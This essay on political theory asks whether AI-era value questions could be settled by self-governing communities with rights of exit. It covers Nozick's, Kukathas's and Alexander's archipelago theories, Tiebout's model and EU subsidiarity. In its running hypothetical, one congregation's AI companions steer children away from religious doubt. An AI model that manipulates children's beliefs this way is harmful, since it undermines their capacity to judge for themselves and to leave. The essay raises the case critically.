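# Letting communities settle AI-era values locally: subsidiarity, rights of exit and archipelago pluralism

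## What would it mean to settle AI-era values locally?

In political theory, an archipelago is a system of many self-governing communities that hold different values and whose members may leave. A community here is any group that makes binding rules for its members, whether it holds land or exists only online. The idea is older than present worries about artificial intelligence, and Robert Nozick, Chandran Kukathas and Scott Alexander each worked out a version of it. It is related to subsidiarity, the principle that a higher level of authority acts only where lower levels cannot achieve the aim well enough. Some writers on AI have taken up the idea because advanced AI will force moral choices on which people disagree, and it is far from obvious that any single body should make them for everyone.

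### What an aligned AI leaves open

Much technical work on AI safety is called alignment. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, the researcher Paul Christiano (2018) defined the word narrowly, calling an AI system A aligned with its operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." Researchers now call this intent alignment. It depends on what the system is trying to do, not on what it knows. In Christiano's example, an assistant that buys apples for someone who prefers oranges is still aligned if it believed the person likes apples. Christiano treated working out which thing is right as a separate problem. An intent-aligned AI may help H think and may ask what H prefers, but its standard is still what H wants.

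Developers seem to be moving toward something like this. *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* describes instruction-following, a close relative of intent alignment, as developers' main alignment target in practice, and predicts that it will remain so until the first AI systems with general human-level ability are built.

Even if they succeed, Christiano's definition leaves open who H is. H may be a single user, a company, a ministry or a whole town, and H still has to decide what to want. At least four such decisions are relevant here.

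- What may AI do to people's beliefs? A system that millions of people consult every day can inform them. It can also produce, at their own request, moral arguments that are persuasive and wrong.
- Are some AIs moral patients, that is, beings whose interests count for their own sake? Nobody has an agreed test for consciousness in machines, so people may build such systems in vast numbers while still disagreeing about whether they can suffer.
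- How far may anyone alter a human mind? Advances in neuroscience might let a believer make himself unable to doubt, or let parents do the same to a child.
- Who gets the new resources? If machines can build factories and solar farms with little human labour, then deserts, the high seas and the space beyond Earth become worth owning.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from Forethought, a research institute that studies the transition to advanced AI, lists digital beings and races for offworld resources among its "grand challenges". It argues that AI able to speed up research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years, so decisions about these challenges would come in quick succession and be hard to reverse. The most extreme outcome is lock-in, a state in which nobody can change a set of values or rulers any more.

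### The local answer and its rivals

The local answer has three parts. Each community decides these questions for its own members. People have an exit right, an enforceable claim to leave a community whose answers they reject, which is more than the absence of a law against leaving. A global layer, an institution above the communities, keeps the peace between them and protects exit. Most advocates want this layer to be thin, meaning that it does little else.

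The parts depend on one another. Local decision-making gives whoever runs a community unchecked power over its members unless they can leave. The right to leave depends in turn on a global layer, because otherwise it lasts only as long as the community chooses to honour it.

*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a 2026 survey of proposals for the world after artificial general intelligence, groups ideas of this type as "liberal pluralism". According to the survey, their moral core is opposition to domination, meaning that no agent, however wise or capable, has the right to impose its values on others. A liberal pluralist would not object if everyone freely came to share one set of values, since variety for its own sake is not the aim. The survey also identifies an awkward feature of the design, which is that securing a right to leave any community requires a mechanism that can override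 every community, and nobody can leave that mechanism.

One alternative to settling values locally is to settle them once for the whole world. Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" would have an AI work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, and act where their wishes agree. In the "long reflection", which Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) describes, humanity would first make itself safe from calamity and then debate what makes a good life. *Viatopia* argues only for keeping options open, and treats the long reflection as one way to do that. An authority could also prescribe values for the world. None does so today, but *Positive Alignment* (2026) gives China as a national example, where the law requires generative AI and recommendation systems to align with the core socialist values set by the Communist Party.

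The world could even end up with a single answer without anyone choosing it. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that training chatbots on human ratings in the usual way fits them to average preferences and obscures legitimate differences between groups, though it acknowledges that developers could design feedback methods that preserve disagreement. If they do not, a few models that most of the world uses could spread one averaged set of values further than any legislature could.

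At the opposite extreme, each person decides alone, with a personal AI that works out its owner's wishes and bargains with other people's AIs. This frees people from their neighbours' opinions, but it works badly for things they have to do together, such as running a school or agreeing on who counts as a person. It also offers no way to notice a mistake that everybody is making at once. *Mapping Positive Visions* grants that centralised extrapolation has an advantage here. An archipelago only partly remedies shared mistakes, by letting communities that answer differently see how the others fare.

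Local choice would also need AI systems that differ from place to place. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) notes that most research on plural values tries to make a single AI better at representing diverse views, and instead favors having many separate sources of authority over AI. *Positive Alignment* describes a similar scheme, in which intermediary institutions adapt general models for different communities.

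### Three communities and their companions

How a person leaves a community depends on what kind it is. A territorial community governs whoever lives in a place, and a person leaves it by moving away. A membership-based community, such as a church or a professional body, governs its members wherever they live, and a person leaves it by resigning. A virtual community exists online and writes part of its law into software, and a person leaves it by closing an account and taking their data elsewhere, if the software allows it. Real groups often combine these kinds, as when a religious order owns a valley.

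Suppose companies offer AI companions that help raise children. A companion talks with a child every day from infancy, teaches, comforts, remembers, and reports to the parents. Suppose also that the companions are intent-aligned and that each community decides what its own companions are for.

The first community is a town whose council forbids AI companions for children under twelve, because most residents believe that small children should learn attachment from people. The second is a congregation spread across several cities. It gives every family a companion that teaches children the faith from the age of three and, at the elders' direction, steers conversation away from doubt. The third is an online network of families. Parents may set up a companion as they please, but no family may delete a long-running one without a hearing, because members regard it as a moral patient.

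Suppose a father in the congregation wants his daughter to get straight answers when she asks whether the faith is true. The standard names for his options come from the economist Albert O. Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Exit means leaving, as when a customer switches brands, and voice means trying to change things from inside by argument, protest or vote. The father can petition the elders, or resign and take his daughter with him. A mother in the town who wants a companion for her son can campaign for a new council or move.

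Each of these departures has an exit cost, which is everything a person loses by leaving, including property, income, family, status and familiar surroundings. The mother may have to sell a house and give up a job. The father need not move, but he may lose his friends, his job and perhaps his marriage. A family in the network can close its account in a minute, but it has to leave behind the companion and six years of shared memories.

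Hirschman at first assumed that exit was generally no burden unless loyalty held people back, and that voice was a burden because it takes time, effort and perhaps money. In a later essay he limited this reasoning to normal times. The protests after the American invasion of Cambodia and the shootings at Kent State University had reminded him that people do not always find speaking up a burden. Parents may well not find it one when they are fighting over how a community brings up its children. Exit and voice also affect each other. If the parents who most dislike the congregation's companion leave first, those who stay lose their best advocates.

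The global layer would leave the town's ban, the congregation's doctrine and the network's theory of machine minds alone. It would have to step in if the congregation kept the father's savings when he resigned, or if the network refused to release a child's medical and school records. It would also need a rule for cases where one parent leaves, the other stays, and both want custody of their child. If the network's companions began talking to the town's eight-year-olds through an online game, the network's choice would create an externality, an effect on outsiders who never agreed to it.

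The companions themselves raise harder cases. Suppose the congregation's companion works so well that no child who grows up with one can seriously imagine leaving. The right to leave then means little, even though nobody has blocked it. To intervene, the global layer would have to decide where education ends and capture begins, which is the kind of question the arrangement was supposed to leave to communities. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* lists religious education and family practices among the matters on which people already dispute whether an intervention prevents domination or imposes values, and it finds no reason to expect advanced AI to make the line easier to draw. Another problem arises if the network's members are right about companions. A family that moves to the town and switches its companion off there would then have done a serious wrong, but the law there would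 treat it only as a breach of a rule about appliances.

### Sorting by residence

The standard model of what happens when everyone chooses a community by moving comes from the economist Charles Tiebout's *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956). Tiebout was writing about public goods such as schools, police and beaches, not moral values. Paul Samuelson and Richard Musgrave had argued that no market can find the right level of spending on such goods, because rational taxpayers will understate how much they want them and hope to enjoy them at other people's expense. Tiebout accepted this for national spending, but he argued that people reveal which local goods they want when they move, for example by picking a suburb for its schools and paying the taxes that go with them.

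In this model, town governments don't need to study what their residents want. Each offers a fixed package of taxes and services, and people move to the town whose package suits them best. The more communities there are, and the more they differ, the closer each resident comes to getting what they want. The economic argument for an archipelago applies the same reasoning to values instead of services such as beaches. It rests on seven assumptions, which the table lists alongside the case of the companions.

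| Tiebout's assumption | What it would mean for parents choosing among companion rules |
|---|---|
| People are fully mobile and have fixed preferences | Leaving costs nothing, and companions do not change what families want |
| People have full knowledge of how communities differ | Parents can tell what each community's companions really teach |
| There are many communities | Some community suits each family in its companion rules and in everything else |
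| Jobs tie nobody down; everyone may as well live on dividends | No parent stays for the sake of work |
| Services in one community have no spillovers on others | One community's companions never affect another's children |
| Each package has an ideal number of residents, because something such as land is fixed | Communities have a size beyond which newcomers make things worse |
| Communities below that size seek residents, and those above it shed them | A family that leaves can count on a welcome only where there is room |

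Tiebout relaxed some of these assumptions. If lifeguards organise and win higher wages, taxes rise in every beach town, and residents who care little for swimming must decide whether the tax saving from leaving is worth the cost of moving. The higher that cost, the worse the match between people and places. Spillovers are a bigger problem for the model. A town gains when its neighbour sprays trees against Dutch elm disease and suffers when its neighbour polices badly. Where such effects are large, Tiebout thought some integration of governments might be needed, as with state police and the FBI. By his reasoning, a higher level of government may have a role even when communities are at peace and everyone is free to leave.

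Communities also have limited room. Tiebout imagined a town whose 13,000 residents need 500 yards of beach. If the beach is 600 yards long, the town cannot double, and latecomers must settle for the next best place. Zoning laws and informal agreements among estate agents keep the numbers down. The right to leave one community therefore does not include a right to enter another, and a parent who is completely free to leave may still have nowhere suitable to go.

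The requirement that movers be fully informed may be less strict than it looks. *Establishing the Micro Foundations of a Macro-Level Theory*, which draws on a survey of more than 500 households, argues that a minority of informed movers who shop around can put enough pressure on local governments to benefit everybody. This is plausible for taxes and school budgets but less so for AI companions. Well-informed movers may want something quite different from what other families want, and their shopping around doesn't help a child whose parents misjudged what the companion would teach.

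Tiebout also considered a more extreme version of his model, with an unlimited number of communities and no minimum size. Everyone then gets exactly the package he or she wants, but the solution may reduce to the "trite one of making each person his own municipal government," which is the rival arrangement in which everybody decides alone. The model avoids this result only if people need one another's company or goods that they can produce only together.

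Advanced AI would make one of Tiebout's assumptions more realistic and another less so. He assumed that jobs tie nobody to a place, which would be closer to the truth than it was in 1956 if machines took over most work and people lived on dividends or transfers. He also assumed that people's preferences are fixed before they choose where to live, but a child raised partly by an AI companion will judge the community by values the companion helped form.

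## How do the archipelago theories work?

Tiebout's model sorts people by the taxes and services they want. Three later theories extend the idea to whole ways of life. The philosopher Robert Nozick published his in 1974, in the last part of a book defending a minimal state. In 2003 the political theorist Chandran Kukathas built one on freedom of conscience, and the blogger Scott Alexander sketched another in a 2014 post about an imaginary chain of islands. All three let communities live by rules that outsiders find repugnant. They disagree most about the authority above the communities. Nozick keeps it small, Kukathas distrusts it altogether, and Alexander gives it an army and a school curriculum.

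### Nozick's imagined worlds

A minimal state protects people against force, theft and fraud, enforces contracts and does nothing else. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) admitted that this seems unexciting compared with what utopian writers imagined, and wondered whether anyone would fight for it. So he turned to the theory of utopia. Utopia is supposed to be the best possible world, but different worlds are best for different people, so Nozick looked for a sense in which one world could be best for everybody living in it.

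Suppose you can create any world you like, inhabitants included, by imagining it. Everyone in your world has the same power, so they may stay or leave for a world they imagine and like better, and the people in that world may leave in turn. Nozick called a world an association if all its rational inhabitants are free to leave, and an "east-berlin" if some of them are not. An association is stable if no member can imagine another association that she would rather live in and believes would last. The last condition matters because anyone can imagine a world full of adoring servants, but servants who were free to leave would soon do so.

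In a stable association, no smaller group could leave and make all its members better off. If five people produce goods worth 50 a year and one of them rules as monarch and keeps 30, the other four share 20, or 5 each. They can imagine the same association without him, in which they would produce 40, or 10 each, so they leave. He can keep them only if he takes no more than 10, the amount his presence adds. Nozick noted that this stability condition is close to what game theorists call the core, the set of ways to divide goods that no coalition can improve on for itself.

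A group applies the same test to applicants as to members, which is whether the others are better off with her. If a woman would raise a group's total from 40 to 48, the group will not give her 9, because the others would lose 1. It would like to give her 3 and keep 5, but another group that values her equally would gain by offering 5, a third would gain by offering 7, and the bidding stops only at about 8. The groups cannot agree to hold her share down, because she can always imagine one more group outside the agreement. Nozick concluded that in a stable association each person receives her marginal contribution, the amount her presence adds for the others, much as workers do in economic models of a competitive labour market.

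Members may choose a different rule, such as equal shares, but only if they all accept it, because a dissenter would move elsewhere. They may also give away part of their own share. A person can gain more from membership than the others give up to provide it, since good company is valuable and takes little effort to offer. Nozick therefore thought that people would prefer to live among others whose talents match and complement their own, rather than be the one indispensable person in a world of inferiors.

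Nozick's argument is informal. He did not prove that stable associations exist, and he gave a case in which they would not. Suppose a group of n people produces n² and divides it equally. Ten people then have 10 each and eleven have 11 each, so everyone keeps moving to a larger group. The rule of paying members what they add also fails. The tenth member adds 19 by raising the total from 81 to 100, but ten people cannot each receive 19 out of 100. The bidding argument works only if groups eventually stop gaining from size, which is why Tiebout had to give every town an ideal number of residents.

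A creator could also imagine people who want above all to be his slaves, and no other world could tempt them away. To exclude this, Nozick stipulated that nobody may describe a world so that it follows logically that its inhabitants most want to live there, or give them a past that he knows will cause them to want it. Real communities face no such ban. Parents and teachers shape what children want all the time, and the congregation whose AI companions steer children away from doubt would be deliberately doing what Nozick had to forbid to make his model work.

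### Does the minimal state follow?

Nozick listed four ways in which real life departs from the model. People cannot create the neighbours they want, so a community may never find enough members. Communities get in each other's way and need ways to defend themselves and settle disputes. Learning about other communities and moving to one takes time and money. Finally, some communities may keep their members ignorant of the alternatives so that they stay, which raises the problem of how to enforce freedom of movement.

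The model then reduces to a society with a wide range of communities, which people may enter if the members admit them, leave if they wish and try to reshape. Nozick called it a meta-utopia, a setting in which people may try out different utopias but may not impose one on others. He found it incredible that one kind of society could be best for people as different as Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses, Casey Stengel and the reader's parents. Even people who share values weigh them differently, and several communities can offer more combinations of those values than one can. If there were a single best society, Nozick thought human beings too complicated for anyone to work out its design just by thinking about it. He thought it safer to let people try many designs and drop the ones that fail.

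When some conditions of an ideal can't be met, meeting as many of the others as possible can be worse than departing further from it. Nozick therefore claimed only to make a case that the meta-utopia is better than arrangements still further from the model.

Nozick also claimed that the meta-utopia is the minimal state, and that this gives an argument for such a state that does not depend on his theory of rights. In *The framework for utopia*, the philosopher Ralf Bader found three arguments for this claim in Nozick's text and thought that none of them establishes it.

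One argument for the minimal state is that it is inspiring because people can form different utopian communities within it. But many larger states also leave room for experiments in living, and someone who dislikes diversity has no reason to find it inspiring.

Bader found the argument that the minimal state is common ground more promising. Any state that does more must forbid some kind of community that somebody may want to live in. If nobody does, the extra prohibitions are unnecessary. A critic can reply that the minimal state also excludes some people, namely those whose idea of utopia includes forcing it on others. Nozick called them imperialists, as distinct from missionaries, who only want to persuade. Philosophical Disquisitions' *What is Utopia?* (2016), a blog essay that draws on Bader, concludes that the theory cannot accommodate imperialist communities and so loses some of its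 neutrality. Bader answered that imperialists may have their community and run it as they like, and that the framework stops them only from conquering other people. They will not be fully satisfied, but no arrangement can satisfy everyone if some people are content only when others are not.

Nozick's argument from utopia sets an upper limit on the state, but Bader pointed out that it leaves open whether a smaller state, or none, might do as well. It also gives no account of property, although Nozick wanted the central authority to stop communities from seizing one another's assets. Stability depends only on whether a community's current members would rather live elsewhere, so a community could achieve it by killing discontented members or manipulating their preferences. Nozick's theory of rights forbids the killing, but the argument from utopia was supposed to work without that theory.

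Nozick's remaining argument is that the minimal state is the best means of getting closer to utopia. The cost of moving weakens this argument. Suppose a family would gain 5 by changing communities, but the move costs 6. The family stays, and its community looks stable although the family would rather be somewhere else. If the state paid 2 towards the move, the family would move and get closer to its own idea of utopia, but the state would no longer be minimal. Whether such help is worth the money is an empirical question, and the answer may differ from place to place. Worse, the same kind of reasoning could support forcing a member to stay, for the benefit of the rest, if her departure would make the community collapse.

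The two halves of Nozick's book conflict most directly over exit. His theory of rights lets a person sign a contract to remain in a community and lets the community hold her to it if she changes her mind. But his argument from utopia requires that she be free to leave, because a community she now wants to leave is no longer a utopia for her. Bader therefore thought it most charitable to read the chapter on utopia as extra support for a state that Nozick had already defended on other grounds. Nozick himself later gave priority to rights. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, he held in 2001 that a society may coercively demand only an "ethics of respect", consisting of rights against interference.

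### Kukathas and liberty of conscience

Nozick's model depends on what people want, which might be trivial, while Kukathas was concerned with what people cannot bring themselves to do. *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003) describes a free society as an archipelago of competing and overlapping jurisdictions, where other theorists had seen a hierarchy with a state on top. Kukathas argued that people are disposed to follow their conscience, that acting against it causes them anguish, and that some would rather die than do so. He concluded that nobody should force people to act against their conscience.

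Norton (2003), reviewing the book in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, explains how freedom of association follows from freedom of conscience. People usually need others to live as their conscience requires, so they must be free to form groups. Each group sets its own rules and enforces them on its members, and anyone who will not comply leaves or is expelled. This freedom matters even to people who have no interest in freedom, such as a man who wants to spend his life under a strict religious rule. The society is liberal because people can form islands and move between them, though the islands themselves need not be liberal.

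Most contemporary liberals derive toleration from another value. John Rawls derived it from justice, and the Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka from autonomy, a person's ability to examine and revise her way of life. Kymlicka would therefore not tolerate a group that denies girls an education. Kukathas made toleration a first principle, so he had no deeper value to invoke against such a group. He also doubted that everybody needs autonomy. His example was a Muslim fisherman in Kelantan, Malaysia, who knows little of the world beyond his village and could hardly evaluate his beliefs. But the fisherman has enough to eat, family and friends, pride in his skill and a religion that gives his life meaning. Kukathas suggested that he may have an interest in being left undisturbed.

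Kukathas would tolerate groups without giving them rights, whereas Kymlicka would grant minority cultures special rights to protect themselves. Kavalski (2005) reports in *Emilian Kavalski on The Liberal Archipelago* that Kukathas considers neither local nor national communities worth preserving for their own sake, and sees political communities as largely accidents of convention or geography. A community's authority requires only that its members go along with it, not that they chose it. The fisherman meets this condition without ever having considered an alternative.

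*Can a Liberal Society Tolerate Illiberal Elements?* (Kukathas, 2001) compares two imaginary societies that both condemn aggression but differ on whether outsiders may protect people from their own community. In the Federation of Liberty, the ban on aggression applies between communities, so nobody may attack a community that leaves outsiders alone, whatever it does to its own members. In the Union of Liberty, the ban protects every individual everywhere. People in the Union may still live without private property or free speech, but only if they have explicitly agreed to it, and outsiders may intervene if they have not.

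The Federation allows very bad outcomes. A community may keep people against their will or raise them never to think of leaving, and even slavery could be lawful there. Outsiders may broadcast news of a better life, but they may not require the community to let the broadcasts in. If a captive escapes, nobody has to send her back, because a group has no right to its members. A captive could also appoint agents to rescue her. But the agents may not force their way in to check whether anyone needs rescuing, so the people who are worst off are the least likely to get help.

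The Union would stop all this. It would also stop tariffs, drug laws and compulsory schooling, because they restrict people who have not agreed to them. Parents' authority over their children would face the same objection. Communities cannot be left to judge whether they themselves respect liberty, so the Union needs a court with the final word on what liberty requires. Kukathas expected the most powerful groups to capture that court. It could then suppress dissenters in the name of liberty, including libertarians who understand liberty differently.

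Kukathas saw no third possibility and admitted that the choice was an unhappy one, but he preferred the Federation because he thought no power should become a final court of appeal from which nobody can dissent. He added that a strong central authority does not guarantee freedom. He argued that the most libertarian constitution the world has known accommodated slavery, and that the Union's most notable defender, an allusion to Abraham Lincoln, was prepared to preserve slavery for the Union's sake. The example only partly supports Kukathas, since the Union's army ended slavery in the South.

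The archipelago is liberal because members are free to leave, but nobody in the Federation is responsible for securing that freedom. A member is allowed to leave and may hope for shelter if she gets away, but she has no enforceable right of exit. Mises Review's *The Inviolable Conscience* (2005) notes that Kukathas openly sympathised with some forms of anarchism but did not rule out every role for the state.

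Several sympathetic readers want the state to do more. Norton accepts illiberal groups but wants everyone to have an education and some way to make a living outside their group, and wants the state to intervene when parents refuse a child medical care. Baccarini and Perhat (2021), in *Living According to Conscience*, share Kukathas's aim but argue that merely having a right not to be stopped from leaving protects conscience too weakly. Their objection is awkward for Kukathas because it appeals to conscience, the value he puts first, whereas feminist and egalitarian critics start from values he does not put first.

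### Alexander's UniGov

*Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (Alexander, 2014) develops a political theory from a role-playing game. For about a year, some two dozen players ran small states on an invented planet, including liberal democracies, monastic orders and a tribe of violent cannibals. A world government protected each state from the others and kept it at the level of technology its founders had chosen.

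Alexander started from a weakness in the liberal rule that people may do as they like unless they harm others. If harm means only violence and theft, the rule doesn't cover other things that affect people, such as tobacco advertising or the open boxes of free donuts that kept ruining his diet. But anyone can claim to be harmed if the definition includes indirect damage to culture. One side wants to ban gay marriage because of its supposed effects on society, another wants to ban religious schools, and the arguments over such bans never end. Freedom of religion had worked because it let Catholics and Protestants live in peace without first settling who was right. Alexander wanted the same arrangement for whole cultures.

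Alexander imagined a wizard who reveals an uninhabited archipelago and gives a free ship to any group large enough to found a colony. Conservatives start a community that bans sexual deviancy. Others ban slurs, business regulation, or donuts in the doctors' lounge. Most communities have a charter and admit only people who accept it, and they may be absolute monarchies or direct democracies. A united government, UniGov, sits above them. Its duties make a fairly long list, though Alexander wrote that it "does very very little".

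| UniGov's task | What it does | How this limits the communities |
|---|---|---|
| Peace | Runs an army, paid for by all communities, that crushes invaders | They may not make war on each other |
| Externalities | Stops a community whose carbon emissions threaten others, by force if it refuses | They lose control of activities that harm outsiders |
| "Memetic contamination" | Keeps out broadcasts and goods that a community does not want | They may not press their ideas on unwilling neighbours |
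| Exit | Gives anyone who asks at an embassy a free ticket out, and threatens to destroy a city that holds people back | They may not use any coercion to keep a member |
| Children | Enforces strict laws on child-rearing and teaches every child about the other communities and how to leave | They do not fully control what their children learn |
| Tax avoidance by moving | Taxes people more if they use one community's schools and then leave for a cheaper one | They gain less by luring such people with low taxes |
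| New starts | Runs a capital that admits everybody, and gives ships to groups with enough support | Their members always have somewhere else to go |

Alexander first said the army's only job was to repel invaders, but in the next paragraph he also used it against polluters. The tasks also conflict with each other. Each community is supposed to decide how much contact it has with the outside world, but a UniGov teacher visits every community to tell the children about the other communities they could join. A community founded to keep the outside world away would see that class as contamination. Alexander gave the class priority because a child may be too young, frightened or indoctrinated to know that she can leave, and he conceded that there was no perfect solution.

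Alexander also admitted that people rarely use their freedom to leave. Americans can move to Canada, which has the same language, a developed economy and policies that many of them say they prefer, but hardly anyone goes. Moving between the fifty states is easier still, and few people do it for political reasons. Property, friends, family and jobs keep people where they are, so those who can leave a country are mostly refugees with nothing to lose and the very rich. Alexander did not think the archipelago was a practical solution, but he recommended moving a little in its direction, for instance by letting a conservative Christian law school in Canada keep its rules on sex before marriage, and by encouraging subcultures, especially online.

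The archipelago is less like Patchwork, a scheme Curtis Yarvin blogged about under the pen name Mencius Moldbug, than one version of the post claims. That version calls the archipelago the same utopia as Patchwork and Nozick's. Patchwork divides the world into thousands of small sovereign states, each run by a joint-stock company for its shareholders. Residents are like customers, who can leave but have no say in how the state is run. In Hirschman's terms, they have exit but no voice. Because there is no UniGov over the companies, residents rely on the owners' wish to keep them for protection.

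### Objections to UniGov

*Why I think Archipelago is the worst post on Slate Star Codex*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a utopia has to apply to the real world, and that this one does not because it needs a wizard and empty islands. The post also argues that if anyone may leave and start afresh, people will do so whenever a rule is about to be used against them, until communities have only one or two members each. But if communities must be self-sufficient, they have to be large, and people will put up with oppression in a place that makes the goods they need. These two predictions conflict, and which comes true depends on how much a person loses by leaving.

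The most damaging questions are about UniGov: who serves in its army, who commands it, and who chooses the teachers and writes the curriculum for the class that every child must take. Alexander imagined citizens who are proud to pay UniGov's taxes, but he gave them no vote on how it spends the money, which the critic calls taxation without representation.

In the comments on the post, defenders reply that Alexander offered a model, not a blueprint. They compare it to a crude model of the atom, which explains collisions and chemical reactions and which nobody rejects for failing to explain electric current. One defender uses the archipelago to judge whether a change, such as Texas or California leaving the United States, goes in a good direction. The critic answers that compulsory dog training would make sense in a world where dogs stood seven feet tall, but that we can learn nothing from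 this about dogs in our world.

Defenders can fairly answer the complaint that the wizards are unrealistic, since Nozick's imagined worlds are no more realistic and still help to show what free movement can and cannot achieve. But that answer doesn't address who controls UniGov, the institution that keeps the peace. A model meant to show how people with incompatible values can live in peace has to include that institution, and Alexander did not explain how anyone would choose, check or replace it.

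### How the three compare

| Theory | What the central authority may do | What the theory rests on | What happens to a member who wants to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick | Stop communities from invading or seizing others, and enforce rights and contracts | Individual rights, with experiment as a separate argument | She may go, unless she has signed a contract to stay |
| Kukathas | Help to settle disputes, but not act as final judge of how communities treat their members | Liberty of conscience | She may go if she can get out, and nobody has to return her |
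| Alexander | Keep the peace, control externalities and unwanted influence, tax, teach children and transport people who leave | Peace between people who will never agree, and experiment | UniGov pays for her ticket |

The father who wants his daughter out of the congregation would fare differently under each theory. Nozick's state would protect him as he left, but it could hold him to any promise he had made to the elders to stay until she was grown. In Kukathas's Federation, other communities could take them both in and he could ask outsiders to help him escape, but nobody could enter the congregation to tell the girl that other ways of life exist. Under UniGov, she would have heard about other ways of life in class, and an official would have to decide whether a companion that steers her away from doubt breaks the laws on child-rearing.

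## How does subsidiarity differ from an archipelago?

Subsidiarity also favours the smaller unit, and unlike the archipelago it is already part of the law in some places. The philosopher Andreas Follesdal (2025), in *Subsidiarity*, calls it a "rebuttable presumption for the local". Anyone who wants to move a task or power to a central unit has to show that doing so would better achieve certain objectives. The main difference is that subsidiarity usually divides work among levels of authority that can state their shared objectives, whereas Nozick, Kukathas and Alexander designed their archipelago schemes for people who cannot agree on shared objectives.

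### From Althusius to the European Union

Some Calvinist churches practised a form of subsidiarity in the sixteenth century. According to the Political Theology Network's *Subsidiarity from below*, the Synod of Emden, a church assembly in 1571, ruled that no church should have authority over another. The synod would deal only with matters that congregations and their regional bodies could not solve.

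The Calvinist political thinker Johannes Althusius built a theory of the state on similar lines in a 1603 book. Follesdal and Muñiz Fraticelli (2015), in *The Principle of Subsidiarity as a Constitutional Principle*, explain that he saw communities as supports (*subsidia*) for the needs of individuals. In his theory, communities form a state by covenant, and the state coordinates them with their consent. Althusius knew that communities would not always agree, especially about religion. He advised a ruler to tolerate dissenters, "blinking his eyes" at their worship, if ending a religious dispute would endanger the commonwealth.

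The Catholic Church reached the principle by another route. Endo's (2001) history separates a liberal current, which starts from Emden, from one that runs through the French anarchist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon and the papal letters called encyclicals. The classic statement is in the Vatican's *Quadragesimo Anno* (1931), an encyclical of Pope Pius XI. Pius complained that individualism had all but destroyed the associations between people and the state, leaving the state to do their work as well as its own. He accepted that modern conditions required large organisations for some tasks, but he called it an injustice to give a higher association what "lesser and subordinate organizations can do". He expected that a state that gave up such tasks would be stronger.

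The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 made subsidiarity a general principle of European law. The principle, now in Article 5(3) of the Treaty on European Union, allows the Union to act "only if and in so far as" the member states cannot sufficiently achieve an aim themselves and the Union can achieve it better.

### Holding back and helping

Subsidiarity has two halves, which E-International Relations calls negative and positive subsidiarity. The negative half forbids unnecessary action at the higher level, and the positive half requires the higher level to act when lower units cannot achieve certain ends alone. Pius expressed both in one sentence, writing that social activity should help the members of society and never absorb them.

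Follesdal finds the same pair much earlier, in the Chinese philosopher Mencius. For Mencius, the family is the first to care for those who cannot care for themselves, then the community if the family fails, and the ruler last. The ruler must not tax people so heavily that they cannot do their duty to one another. He must also keep granaries for those with nobody to turn to, such as orphans and old people without children. The Song and Ming dynasties kept such granaries and punished officials who neglected them, though rulers generally ignored Mencius's advice.

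Most archipelago theories emphasize the negative half of subsidiarity much more than the positive half, and only Alexander's UniGov pays for people to leave. A member who is free to leave but cannot afford to therefore has a stronger claim to help under positive subsidiarity than under Nozick's or Kukathas's theory, provided that her freedom to leave is one of the objectives.

If a higher authority may step in to help whenever a lower one fails, somebody has to judge what counts as failure, which is a drawback for the communities being helped. Follesdal and Muñiz Fraticelli raise a related difficulty from Canada, where the Supreme Court considers, in part, whether the provinces are able to deal with a matter. The difficulty is what the centre should do about a province that is able to act but refuses.

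### The European test step by step

Under the European treaties, a proposal for action by the Union has to get through five steps.

1. **Conferral.** Have the member states given the Union any power in this area? If not, the matter stays with them.
2. **Type of power.** Is the power exclusive to the Union? If so, the subsidiarity test does not apply. The typical case for the test is a shared competence, which Article 4 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* covers.
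3. **Sufficiency.** Can the member states sufficiently achieve the aim of the proposed action, whether nationally, regionally or locally? If they can, the Union stays out.
4. **Scale or effects.** Can the Union achieve the aim better because of the scale or effects of the action? If it cannot, it stays out even though the states are failing.
5. **Proportionality.** Does the measure go further than the aim requires? If so, the Union must cut it back.

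EU Monitor lists the middle three steps as the preconditions for subsidiarity. The Union must also give public reasons for its claims, and national parliaments may object to a proposal with a "yellow card". Follesdal cites some critics who suspect that the principle calmed fears of a powerful centre only because nobody was sure what it meant.

Summaries of the test sometimes understate the third step. Under the treaty, states that do a job sufficiently well may keep it even if the Union would do it better. But EUR-Lex's *Principle of subsidiarity*, an official glossary entry, says the Union does not act unless its action is more effective than national, regional or local action. On that reading, a small gain in efficiency would be enough to move a decision upwards.

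### Who sets the aim?

The third and fourth steps both start from "the objectives of the proposed action". Neither step involves judging whether those objectives are good, so whoever chooses them has a large influence on the result.

The congregation whose AI companions steer children away from doubt is plainly failing if the aim is that every child should learn to weigh religious claims for herself, and a higher authority then has grounds to act. If the aim is instead that parents should be able to pass on their faith, the congregation is doing well and the authority should keep out. The facts and subsidiarity's test are the same in both cases. The congregation and its critics disagree about the aim, which the test takes as given.

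Follesdal reaches the same conclusion from European law, writing that "subsidiarity helps only when ultimate objectives are given." The EU's Court of Justice and the European Court of Human Rights both work within legal orders that protect human rights and recognise subsidiarity. When one order puts market freedoms first and the other puts human rights first, arguments from subsidiarity can justify both priorities, so they cannot settle the conflict.

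The Catholic Church has less trouble deciding which authority is competent because its parts profess a common end and accept a common hierarchy. Follesdal and Muñiz Fraticelli point out that the Church has therefore already settled who makes that decision and on what grounds. Communities in an archipelago share no such end or hierarchy. Their only common aims are peace and the right to leave, perhaps with a few others that vary by theorist.

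Within those aims, subsidiarity would still be useful. Neighbouring communities could settle a dispute over a river themselves, and the global layer would step in only if they failed. The global layer might also let communities handle the paperwork when people leave, and take over only where a community does not let them go. But it could not use subsidiarity to decide how a community should raise its children, because the communities share no standard for judging whether an upbringing is sufficient.

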